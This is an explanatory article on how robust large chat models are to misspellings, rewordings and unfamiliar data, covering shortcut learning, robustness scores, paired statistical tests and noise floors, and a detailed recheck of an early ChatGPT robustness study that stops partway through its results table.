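# Robustness of large chat models to changed and unfamiliar inputs, and whether they still learn unsound shortcuts

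## What it means for a chat model to be robust, and what a shortcut is

Robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning system keeps giving right answers when its inputs change or come from an unfamiliar source. For a chat model, a program such as ChatGPT that answers questions in ordinary language, the changes that matter are mostly mundane, such as a misspelt word, a rewording, a sum with different numbers, or a kind of document the developer never collected. People type carelessly, so these failures matter in practice. They also cast doubt on the model's right answers, because if a trivial change makes an answer wrong, the model may have reached the right one by a method that had little to do with the question. Researchers call such a method a shortcut.

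The field has no agreed definition of robustness. *Robustness in Large Language Models*, a survey by Kumar and Mishra (2025), lists the lack of standard definitions among the main obstacles to comparing studies. Its working definition covers accuracy, factuality, safety and fairness, under anything from typing errors to deliberate attack, which is too much for any one test to measure. Whether a model's answers are right or wrong is a narrower question that is still hard to measure, and it excludes attempts to trick a model into producing harmful text.

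### How a chat model is made

In pretraining, the first stage of building a large language model, a developer feeds a neural network an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web, and adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until it predicts the next word or word fragment well. AIwire (2022) reported that the GPT-3.5 series, which included ChatGPT at its launch, was trained on a blend of text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. No person has read all of this material, and the network can pick up any regularity in it, including accidental ones.

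A network fresh from pretraining only continues text, so it may follow a question with another question. Instruction tuning is further training that teaches it to follow requests. For ChatGPT, OpenAI started with dialogues written by human trainers, then used reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank alternative answers, a separate model learns to predict the rankings, and training adjusts the chat model's parameters to favour answers that the separate model scores highly. A developer can leave out the reinforcement learning. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on human demonstrations and highly scored model outputs, and used full reinforcement learning for its successor, text-davinci-003. Both steps train the model towards answers that people wrote or liked, without any check on how it arrives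 at them.

Since late 2024, many chat models have had a further stage of training. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model that learned through reinforcement learning to use a chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. People now call o1 and its successors reasoning models. They write long chains of thought, and users can often set the length.

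"ChatGPT-scale" is more useful as a name for a class of models than as an exact size, because developers mostly keep the sizes of their leading models secret. The class consists of general-purpose models with many billions of parameters, which people use by typing a request rather than retraining the model for each task. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) lists ChatGPT at 175 billion parameters, but also notes that OpenAI had not released its technical details. That figure is the published size of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and is a guess for ChatGPT. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022), a survey, separates medium-sized from huge models at about a billion parameters. BERT-base, the Google model behind much of the older evidence, has 109 million parameters, and GPT-3 has about 1,600 times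 as many.

### Three claims under one name

Kumar and Mishra also sketch a formal definition of robustness as the degree to which a model's output stays "stable or correct" under a change. Stability and correctness are different properties, and people use "robustness" to make at least three separate claims.

One form of robustness is stability, which means that the model's answer stays the same when the input changes but its meaning doesn't. A perturbation is a deliberate change to an input, made to see whether the answer changes. It is meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and the input still contains all the needed information. Misspelling "capital" in a question about the capital of France is such a change.

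Sensitivity is the opposite requirement, that a model's answer should change when the correct answer does. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) gives an example. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies that the actor paid the judge, but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, even though the two sentences contain exactly the same words.

The remaining claim is that accuracy holds on unfamiliar data, with nobody altering anything.

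A program that answers "yes" to every question is perfectly stable but has no sensitivity. Real language models can also show little sensitivity, even to word order. Du and colleagues' survey describes experiments in which researchers pretrained models on sentences with the words in random order, then trained them on ordinary language tasks, and still obtained high accuracy. A test of stability alone would count this insensitivity as a strength. So if a model is called robust only because it passed tests with typing errors, we have no evidence that it would detect a swapped subject and object.

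Wang and colleagues give the standard mathematical form of two of the claims. Stability becomes a worst case:

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{H}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}} \; \max_{|\delta| \le \epsilon} \; \ell[f(x+\delta),\, y]$$

In this formula, x is a question, y its right answer, f the model, and δ a change no larger than some limit ε. The loss ℓ measures how bad an answer is; in the simplest case it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The formula uses the highest loss that any permitted change to each question can cause, averaged over the dataset D. The minimisation at the front represents the developer choosing the model with the lowest average from the set H of possible models. A tester has a finished model and measures only its average worst-case loss. With the 0-or-1 loss, the model gets credit for a question only if it answers every permitted version correctly.

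The formula comes from image recognition, where δ can be a slight change in the brightness of some pixels. Words can't be changed by small numerical amounts, so for text a list of permitted edits replaces the limit ε. Most of the difficulty is in choosing that list, because y stays fixed and someone has to judge whether each edit leaves the right answer unchanged. When a tester picks an edit because it makes the model fail, and people still answer correctly, the edited input is an adversarial example. Testers can't try every edit, so the worst case they find may be milder than the true one.

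Accuracy on unfamiliar data becomes an average:

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{H}} \; \mathbb{E}_{e \sim \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}^e} \; \ell[f(x),\, y]$$

Each e is a distribution, which in practice means a source with its own mix of questions, such as hotel reviews or hospital notes. The formula averages the loss within each source and then across the whole collection Q, so good results on hotel reviews can offset bad results on hospital notes. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one from a source, or of a kind, that differs from the training data. Du and colleagues write this in their survey as P<sub>train</sub>(X, Y) ≠ P<sub>test</sub>(X, Y), meaning that inputs and answers do not occur together with the same probabilities in training and in use.

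Whether a model is judged robust can depend on whether the tester uses average or worst-case accuracy. Suppose a tester writes 100 questions in five versions each, and the model gets one version wrong on 40 questions and none wrong on the other 60. Its average accuracy is 92% of all versions. Its worst-case accuracy, which counts a question as correct only if every version is answered correctly, is 60%.

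The worst-case formula cannot measure sensitivity, because it holds y fixed. The average can, but only if the collection Q contains items that look nearly alike and have different answers, as with the judge and the actor.

### Clever Hans, and two kinds of shortcut

In the early 1900s, a German mathematics teacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse called Hans that tapped out the answers to arithmetic questions with its hoof. A commission of thirteen people looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. He also failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Pfungst worked out that questioners unknowingly tensed as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it, and that Hans stopped tapping when they relaxed.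 Hans was relying on a cue that was almost always correct in the setting where people tested him.

Critics have since objected that Pfungst never got Hans to give a chosen wrong answer by feeding him a false cue. Taking a cue away shows that performance depends on it, but a cue that pointed to a wrong answer would have shown more directly that the horse followed it.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many failures of neural networks are the same phenomenon. In one example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star is at the top right or bottom left, and every moon is at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: sorting by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. New pictures made in the same way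 cannot show which rule the network learned, because all three still work. When the experimenters moved the stars and moons around, the network did no better than chance, because it had learned to sort by position.

Nothing in the training pictures favoured shape. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that which solution counts as intended depends on the observer. They define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test data resembling the training data but fail on data that differ, so by this definition every shortcut is a fault.

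In ordinary usage, a shortcut isn't necessarily a fault, and this wider sense is more useful for judging chat models. A shortcut in this sense is a simple rule or cue that a model uses in place of the reasoning the task calls for. Someone who works out 99 times 7 as 700 minus 7 has taken a sound shortcut, because 99 is 100 minus 1 and so the method must give the right product. The same idea turns 98 times 7 into 700 minus 14. An unsound shortcut gives the right answer on familiar data but has no valid link to it, so it fails on inputs where that pattern no longer holds. For example, answering "contradiction" whenever the word "not" appears is unsound, even if the answer is often right.

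Whether a method is sound therefore depends on whether there is a reason for its rule to hold in cases nobody has looked at yet, not on how simple it is or how often it has been right. Wrong answers alone do not show that a model used a shortcut, since it can also make an arithmetic mistake or misread a rare word. A tester also has to show that the errors occur in the cases where the suspected shortcut would produce them.

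### The record before ChatGPT

Most of the early evidence comes from natural language inference. In this task a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. To build the large datasets SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

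In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues found that the workers habitually used certain words when writing contradictions, such as "nobody", "never" and "sleeping", which contradicts any activity. A simple text classifier that they trained on the hypotheses alone labelled 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI correctly, whereas always choosing the most common label gets about 35%. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) reports that Poliak and co-authors had similar success without the premises on six of the ten inference datasets they tried.

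That shows an unsound shortcut was available, but not that full models used it. Gururangan and colleagues also split the test items into those the premise-free classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three leading models scored 93.4% on the first group of SNLI items and 72.7% on the second. The gap is large, but 72.7% on a three-way choice is far more than these word cues could produce, so the models were doing something else as well. Some cues were also partly legitimate. The word "animal", for example, often marks an entailed hypothesis, and a statement about an animal can validly follow from one about a dog.

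McCoy and colleagues suspected that models assume a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its own words. Models would learn this rule from MultiNLI, since the researchers counted 2,158 training examples that support it and 261 that contradict it. To test this, they built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The word-overlap rule, or one of two narrower versions of it, gives the right answer for half the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. After training on MultiNLI, BERT scored 84% on the ordinary test. On HANS, where chance is 50%, it scored 95 to 99% when the rules were right and 4 to 16% when they were wrong. Crowd workers scored 76% on HANS, but their errors were spread evenly across both halves, and three linguists scored 97%.

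This is much better evidence than a low overall score, because the errors occur exactly where the suspected rules would produce them. BERT failed every item in which the subject and object were swapped, although other work had shown that it handles subject–verb agreement well. McCoy and colleagues infer that BERT probably had the grammatical information, but that its training data had not shown how to apply it to inference.

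Performance fell similarly in other tasks. In *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) trained BERT-base on three tasks and tested it on familiar and unfamiliar data, averaging the results over three runs.

| Task | Familiar test data | Unfamiliar test data | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (MultiNLI) | 84.2% | HANS: 59.8% | 24.4 |
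| Fact-checking (FEVER) | 86.2% | Symmetric set 1: 58.9% | 27.3 |
| Fact-checking (FEVER) | 86.2% | Symmetric set 2: 64.5% | 21.7 |
| Matching duplicate questions (QQP) | 90.9% | PAWS, from Wikipedia: 48.9% | 42.0 |
| Matching duplicate questions (QQP) | 90.9% | PAWS, from QQP: 34.7% | 56.2 |

These figures are the basis for the statement, common in later papers, that BERT loses more than 20 points on unfamiliar data. But researchers built all five unfamiliar sets to defeat shortcuts they already suspected, so the drops measure how much a model loses when its shortcuts lead to wrong answers. The loss could be much smaller on data that simply come from a different source.

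Some evidence suggested that these faults came from small models and narrow training. Du and colleagues report in their survey that performance drops less on unfamiliar data for larger versions of the same model, and that GPT-3, working from a prompt without retraining, beat BERT and its relative RoBERTa on HANS and PAWS in most settings. But GPT-3 still did much better on the HANS items where the shortcut gives the right answer than on those where it gives the wrong one. Geirhos and colleagues doubted that more data alone would help, because cows stand on grass in large photo collections as well as small ones, and a network can go on using the grass to recognise the cow. Instruction tuning adds examples that people wrote to order, and writing examples to order is how the habits got into SNLI.

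A model can score better on a test for a shortcut and still use the shortcut on other inputs. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to BERT's training data, and its accuracy on HANS rose to 100%. They then tested it on another research group's comparisons, such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", with the two animals swapped in the hypothesis. Where word overlap misleads, the extra training had raised accuracy from 28% to 73% on short items but only from 26% to 33% on long ones. The shortcut had gone from sentences like the added examples but largely survived elsewhere. Pretraining on much of the web could likewise remove shortcuts only on inputs like those in the training data, or it could teach the reasoning itself. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, nobody knew whether more data, more parameters and instruction tuning remove unsound shortcuts or only keep them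 from showing up in the tests that people happen to run.

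## Choosing the score and the number of test items

To test which of these happened, the tester first has to choose a score, because the same answers can give a loss of 6% or 12% depending on the formula. Kumar and Mishra point out that researchers agree no more on scores than on definitions.

Suppose a tester asks a model 200 questions, then asks them again with spelling mistakes that leave every question readable. The model gets 180 of the original questions right and 168 of the misspelt ones. It gets 162 questions right both times, 14 wrong both times, 18 right only in the original version, and 6 right only in the misspelt version.

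| Score | How to compute it | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | Accuracy on the originals minus accuracy on the changed versions | 90% − 84% = 6 points |
| Relative drop | Accuracy drop divided by original accuracy | 6 / 90 = 6.7% |
| Attack success rate | Items that went from right to wrong, divided by items right at first | 18 / 180 = 10% |
| Flip rate | Items whose correctness changed in either direction, divided by all items | 24 / 200 = 12% |
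| Worst-case accuracy | Items right in every version, divided by all items | 162 / 200 = 81% |

The accuracy drop is the loss a user would notice over many questions. Gains cancel losses in it, so it can be zero even when many answers have changed between right and wrong. The relative drop is the same loss as a share of the model's original accuracy. The attack success rate leaves out the 6 gains and the 20 questions the model got wrong at first. That makes sense for adversarial examples, since an attacker can only spoil an answer that was right. Wang and colleagues reported a score under this name for ChatGPT. But the rate can never be negative, so random variation always pushes it up.

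The flip rate is the most sensitive sign that a change affects a model at all. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) tested a small chat model, Qwen3 4B Instruct, on 3,380 questions before and after storing part of its working memory at lower numerical precision. Average accuracy changed by 0.13 points, which most testers would report as no effect. Yet in one comparison, 63 answers went from wrong to right and 61 from right to wrong, about twice as many changes as when Rane asked the same questions in a different order.

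Even the flip rate misses some changed answers, because switching from one wrong option to another does not change whether the model is correct. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) reports that when small models were tested with reordered multiple-choice options, these switches made up a growing share of the changed answers as accuracy fell.

### When scores disagree

Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 95% to 88% when the questions are changed, and a weaker model's falls from 60% to 56%. The stronger model loses more points (7 against 4) and a slightly larger share of its original accuracy (7.4% against 6.7%). Its error rate rises from 5% to 12%, a factor of 2.4, while the weaker model's rises by a factor of 1.1. The weaker model looks more robust on all three measures, even though it gets 44% of the changed questions wrong.

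Anyone choosing a model to use should take the stronger one. It is harder to compare models to find out whether training has removed a shortcut, because a weak model's accuracy cannot fall far, and the accuracy of a model that guesses at random does not fall at all. A published drop in accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracies on both the original and the changed inputs.

Thresholds have the same problem. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) applies each kind of change at up to five levels of severity and defines a model's "collapse point" as the mildest level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its own baseline. A model with a baseline of 95% therefore collapses when its accuracy falls just below 76%, which is still well above the baseline of a model that starts at 60%.

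Effective robustness deals with unequal starting points by comparing each model with the trend across other models. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define it as

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

where acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the original data, acc₂ is its accuracy on the changed data, and β is the accuracy on the changed data that the trend predicts from acc₁. If chat models that get 90% of the original questions right typically get 86% of the misspelt ones, the model in the example, at 84%, has an effective robustness of −2 points. The 200 questions alone cannot give this number. The tester also needs results from a range of other models.

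Accuracy on unfamiliar data can closely track accuracy on familiar data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 image-recognition models and plotted one against the other. After they rescaled both axes to stretch the regions near 0% and 100%, the models fell close to a straight line in most settings. For 219 models trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected version of the test. Using a very different design, training for longer or training on more of the same data mostly moved models along the line rather than above it.

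A model that does better on unfamiliar data may simply be more accurate overall. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) fits a line relating accuracy on ImageNet to average accuracy on several unfamiliar versions of it, with a slope of 0.76 and an intercept of −1.49 on log-odds axes. A model with 80% accuracy on ImageNet should therefore average 39% on the unfamiliar versions, and a model with 90% should average 54%. A developer who reported this 15-point gain as new robustness would be mistaken, because the trend already predicts it from the higher ImageNet accuracy.

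This linear relationship does not always hold. Miller and colleagues also trained models to spot tumours in tissue images and tested them on images from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% at the new one.

For chat models, the larger difficulty is deciding what counts as familiar. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) applied the method to more than 350 language models, but drew its baseline from models trained fully on one known dataset. Chat models' training data differs from model to model and is mostly secret. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) found, again for image models, that accuracy on several familiar test sets predicts unfamiliar accuracy better than accuracy on one does. Contamination,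 the presence of test items or close copies of them in the training data, also raises acc₁, so the trend predicts too high an unfamiliar accuracy and the model looks more fragile than it is.

### Paired tests and the number of items

A drop of 6 points on 200 questions could be luck. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Evan Miller (2024) recommends treating the questions as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions and comparing results question by question. He describes the method for two models answering the same questions, but it works equally well for one model answering two versions of each question.

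The 176 questions whose result did not change carry no information about direction, so the exact paired test, known as McNemar's test, uses only the 24 flips. If spelling mistakes had no effect, each flip would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 is then the same as for 24 tosses of a fair coin:

$$p = \frac{2}{2^{24}}\sum_{k=0}^{6}\binom{24}{k} \approx 0.02$$

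A split like this would occur by chance alone about once in 44 tests. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, uses this exact calculation when there are fewer than 25 flips and an approximation otherwise.

A confidence interval is more informative than a p-value because it shows how large the drop might be. Each item scores +1 if it went from right to wrong, −1 if it went from wrong to right and 0 otherwise. The standard error is the square root of the variance of these scores divided by the number of items, here 2.4 points. The 95% interval is the drop plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 1.3 to 10.7 points. A tester who ignored the pairing and treated 90% and 84% as results from two separate sets of questions would get an interval of −0.6 to 12.6 points, and might conclude that accuracy had not dropped.

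With enough data, almost any edit has a statistically significant effect. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) observes that ordinary statistical tests often detect a change in a model's answers after a rewording that makes no difference to the question. It therefore compares the edit under study with a set of such irrelevant rewordings, and counts the edit as having an effect only if the change it produces falls outside the range of changes they produce.

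The tester should settle the number of items before the test. For the usual standards, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, Evan Miller's formula for the number needed comes to

$$n \approx 7.85\,\frac{V}{\delta^2}, \qquad V = \omega^2 + \frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{K}$$

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and V is the variance of the difference in score on a single item. Part of V is ω², the variance of the true difference across items. The rest comes from random variation in the answers, which has variance s₁² for an original item and s₂² for its changed version. This part shrinks as K, the number of answers the tester collects to each version, increases.

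If the model answers each version once, V is the flip rate minus the square of the drop. At a flip rate of 12%, detecting a drop of 6 points takes about 254 items, so the 200 in the example were slightly too few. A drop of 3 points takes about 1,040 items, and a drop of 2 points about 2,350. Evan Miller, using different assumptions, calculates 969 for a difference of 3 points and suggests that new tests have at least 1,000 questions.

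When more questions are not available, collecting more answers to each question helps. In one of his examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Five misspelt versions of 200 questions also give more answers, 1,000 in total, but a model that doesn't know a fact will probably fail all five versions, so the calculation has to treat each original question and its versions as one cluster. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for clustering made the standard error three times as large.

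A study with many models and kinds of change runs many statistical tests. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level give a 64% chance of at least one false positive. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 questions and concluded that claims about their ranking are justified only after both pairing and a correction for multiple comparisons.

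### Measuring the noise floor

Some of the 24 flips would probably have happened without any spelling mistakes, because chat models usually choose each next word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how often they pick a less likely word. The noise floor is the flip rate between two runs on identical inputs.

A model can change its verdict on many individual items between runs even when the totals barely change. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 the same 18 flawed items twice. The model rejected 9 the first time and 8 the second, but it gave the same verdict both times on only 11.

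Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely word, reduces this variation but does not reliably remove it. Servers process requests in batches, and rounding varies slightly with which requests share a batch. A rounding difference can change one word, which then affects the rest of the answer. In Rane's runs at temperature zero, restarting the program altered 25% of the texts and flipped 1.38% of the graded results. Asking the same questions in a different order flipped 1.72%. Software that makes the arithmetic independent of the batch brought both flip rates to zero, but people who use a model through a company's servers usually cannot install it.

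A noise floor measured in one study doesn't apply to another. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, ran 150 tasks ten times each at temperature zero. The result changed at least once on 0.7% of tasks for Llama 3.1 8B, 2.0% for Llama 3.3 70B and 2.7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), the number of flips between two runs ranged from 0 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 32 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026), which studies models repeatedly fed their own output, reports a floor of about 35% at a temperature of 0.8 and warns against applying that figure at other temperatures.

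The tester measures the floor by running the same questions several times with every setting unchanged and averaging the flip rate over all pairs of runs. Two runs are too few because the flip rate can vary widely from pair to pair. Pairs of Rane's three restarts differed on 25 to 62 items, and a check that took its floor from the pair with the fewest differences rejected a setup in which nothing had changed. Rane recommends at least three runs, some of them with the questions shuffled.

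The changed questions need repeated runs too. Let p be the probability that the model gets an item right in its original form and q the probability for its changed form. The expected flip rate for that item, minus the average of the two floors, is

$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[2p(1-p)+2q(1-q)\right]=(p-q)^2$$

This is zero only if the change makes no difference to the item. If the floor is computed from the originals alone, the result can be negative even when the change has a real effect.

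In the running example, suppose the model always gets 170 of the original questions right, always gets 10 wrong, and has an even chance on the remaining 20. Two identical runs will differ on about 10 questions, with about 5 gains and 5 losses, so the noise floor is 5%. If the misspelt questions have the same floor, about 7 of the 12 points in the flip rate are due to the spelling. The attack success rate between two identical runs would be about 2.8%. The paired test doesn't need this correction, because random variation produces gains as often as losses.

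### The worst of several versions

Worst-case accuracy is much more vulnerable to noise. Suppose the same model answers five rewordings of each question, once each, and the rewordings have no effect. It still gets the 170 secure questions right every time, but each of the 20 uncertain ones has a 1 in 32 chance of being right all five times. Worst-case accuracy is then 85.3%, and a tester who compares it with the average of 90% will report a 4.7-point drop that the wording did not cause. If the model instead had a 90% chance of getting each question right, worst-case accuracy would be 0.9⁵, or 59%.

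Studies report that failures rise steeply when each question is tested in more versions. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) tests the small model Qwen2.5-3B on paraphrased factual questions. It found 84 failures with one paraphrase per question, and 182 when failing any of five paraphrases counted as a failure. Some questions probably have one wording that the model fails on. But some of the increase would occur even if the model were asked the same wording five times, and the two counts aren't enough to separate these causes.

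Picking the lowest-scoring version of the whole test has a similar but smaller effect, about 1.3 points for five versions in the example. This affects the drops that *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports from single runs.

A fair baseline for the worst version's score is the worst score from the same number of identical runs. Alternatively, the tester can use one set of runs to find the worst version and a fresh set to score it. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends held-out data for the opposite error, in which a developer tries many prompts on a set of questions and reports the best score on those same questions.

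### What counts as an error

Some responses cannot be graded because the model refuses, reaches the output length limit, or answers in a format the grading program cannot read. Chen and colleagues counted unreadable and cut-off outputs as errors but recorded them separately. Malformed output made up 30% of the failures of Llama 3.1 8B, so much of that model's apparent weakness was a failure to produce a usable answer. The share was 7% for Llama 3.3 70B and less than 1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

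This choice can change the conclusion. Suppose that, of the 18 newly wrong responses in the example, 5 were cut off and 3 were refusals. If the tester leaves those 8 questions out of both versions, 192 remain, and accuracy falls from 89.6% on the original version to 87.5% on the changed one. Ten answers go from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right. The drop is then 2.1 points instead of 6, and p is 0.45 instead of 0.02.

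Whether to count refusals and cut-off answers as wrong depends on the claim. They are failures for someone who relies on the model, because that person gets no usable answer. They are very weak evidence of a shortcut, because the model never gave the answer the shortcut would produce. The safest practice is to report right, wrong, refused, cut-off and unreadable answers separately for each version, and to give the drop in score both with refusals and cut-off answers counted as wrong and with them left out. A tester can also raise the length limit and rerun the cut-off items, as long as both versions get the new limit. One estimate of the noise floor in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* compared runs with different length limits, so it mixed the effect of the limit with random variation.

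A refusal can also be the right answer. Golsefid includes questions deliberately made unanswerable, for example by removing a necessary number, and gives full marks only to a response that points out the problem. If a model refuses to answer after a change meant to preserve the question's meaning, the tester should first check that the change did not remove information needed to answer it.

*ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that better prompts and answer-reading programs corrected systematic errors but left the variation between runs unchanged. Using another language model as the grader adds further variation. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a grading model gave the same verdict on identical inputs 93 to 97% of the time at temperature zero, and rewording its instructions changed its verdicts more than rerunning it did.

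The prompt and the method of extracting an answer can also change how models rank. *SafetyRepro* (2026) varied both on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. When models wrote out their answers, 36 combinations of settings produced four of the six possible rankings. When the tester instead read the probabilities the models gave to each option, all 12 combinations produced the same ranking. But on ToxiGen, a test about hateful language, this second method produced three rankings.

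A model should be tested at the temperature at which people will use it. Evan Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right varies evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, each chance becomes either 0 or 1. This removes the variation between runs but triples the variation between questions, which repeating the questions cannot reduce. Collecting several answers to each question at the normal temperature is a better way to reduce noise. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) used this approach, collecting ten answers to each original prompt and ten to each changed one at a temperature of 0.8.

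The amount of reasoning also matters, because longer answers have more chances to diverge. Rane tried seven server settings that should not affect the output. They flipped at most 0.41% of results on a multiple-choice exam, but between 4.5% and 6.5% on competition mathematics, where the model writes long derivations. A reasoning model at high effort therefore needs its own noise floor, and a length limit high enough that it does not fail the changed questions merely because they take longer to work through.

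## The first robustness test of ChatGPT, checked step by step

In February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT appeared, Wang and colleagues tested it on nine tasks made from altered or recently collected text and compared it with nine other models. They later presented the study at a workshop of ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference. Checking the study is good practice for judging published claims about robustness, because the paper gives enough detail to recalculate most of the numbers.

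The team tested ChatGPT's version of 13 February 2023, which OpenAI has long since replaced. OpenAI did not yet let programs send questions to ChatGPT, so the team collected answers from the web page, according to lead author Wang's tutorial slides, *On the Robustness of ChatGPT (and NLP Foundation Models)* (2023). ChatGPT was also unavailable in mainland China, so one co-author, who lived in the United States, ran every test of OpenAI's models. These constraints kept the study small. Wang and colleagues count 2,089 test items, but the sizes in their table of datasets add up to 2,237, a difference of 148. Two of the tasks have 148 items each, so they may have left one of these out of the total.

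The team tested every model zero-shot, with a prompt that contained an instruction and the test item but no worked examples. DeBERTa-L and BART-L are small models related to BERT, with 435 and 407 million parameters. For the inference tasks, the team used versions of these two with further training on natural language inference. GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, OPT and BLOOM are openly available models of 6 to 176 billion parameters that only continue text. Flan-T5 and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 had instruction tuning.

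### Altered sentences, product reviews and synthetic patients

Five of the nine tasks come from AdvGLUE, an altered version of GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. The alterations include typing errors, irrelevant strings of characters and rewrites by people. In SST-2 the model decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, and in QQP whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. The other three tasks are forms of inference. MNLI, the test called MultiNLI above, has three possible answers. In QNLI the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and in RTE whether one sentence follows from another.

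*Adversarial GLUE*, the paper that introduced the collection, reports that around 90% of the examples produced by most existing automatic attacks either changed the question's meaning or misled human annotators too. The collection's examples were therefore filtered carefully. The attacks used to create them targeted surrogate models, which stand in for the models tested later. Attacks aimed at ChatGPT itself might have exposed worse failures.

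ChatGPT failed an item about Genghis Khan. The question is what kind of water body is said to hide his burial site, and the accompanying sentence recounts a folk tale that someone diverted a river over the grave. The sentence contains the answer, so the right label is "entailment". ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 both answered "not entailment" when the meaningless string "@uN66rN" was placed before the question. Wang and colleagues do not give either model's answer without the string, so readers can't tell whether it caused the errors.

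Some of the items left after filtering are still debatable. ChatGPT lost a point for treating a request to translate something into English as equivalent to a misspelt request to translate it from Bengali into English. It lost another for treating a question about the best "things" in "Hog Kong" as different from one about the best "thing" in Hong Kong. To match the answer key, one has to read the translation requests strictly and the Hong Kong questions leniently, and a careful person could get either one wrong.

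ANLI is another collection of inference items. People wrote items that fooled a model but that other people could still understand. They worked in three rounds, and the team used the 1,200 test items from the last and hardest round. The final adversarial task is to translate 30 AdvGLUE sentences into Chinese.

To test ChatGPT on unfamiliar data, the team used two datasets released in 2022, because it was reportedly trained on web text up to 2021. One contains product reviews from Flipkart, an Indian online shop. The team kept the 331 reviews of 150 to 160 characters and asked ChatGPT whether each was positive, neutral or negative. The other, DDXPlus, contains records of synthetic patients, including their age, sex, first complaint and answers to a doctor's questions. The team sampled 100 patients, translated their records from French, and asked ChatGPT to choose one of 49 conditions or "cannot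 decide" for each.

### The reported results

The six adversarial columns give the percentage of failures, so lower is better. The last two columns give F1, for which higher is better. For one class, such as positive reviews, F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's positive labels that are correct and the share of positive reviews that it labeled positive.

| Model | QQP | RTE | SST-2 | QNLI | MNLI | ANLI | Flipkart | DDXPlus |
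|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Number of items* | *78* | *81* | *148* | *148* | *121* | *1,200* | *331* | *100* |
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 20.0 | 4.0 |
| DeBERTa-L | 39.7 | 60.5 | 66.9 | 46.6 | 64.5 | 69.3 | 60.6 | 4.5 |
| BART-L | 62.8 | 56.8 | 56.1 | 52.0 | 58.7 | 57.7 | 57.8 | 5.3 |
| GPT-J | 59.0 | 56.8 | 48.7 | 50.0 | 73.6 | 66.5 | 28.0 | 2.4 |
| Flan-T5-L | 59.0 | 56.8 | 40.5 | 50.0 | 48.8 | 68.6 | 58.3 | 8.4 |
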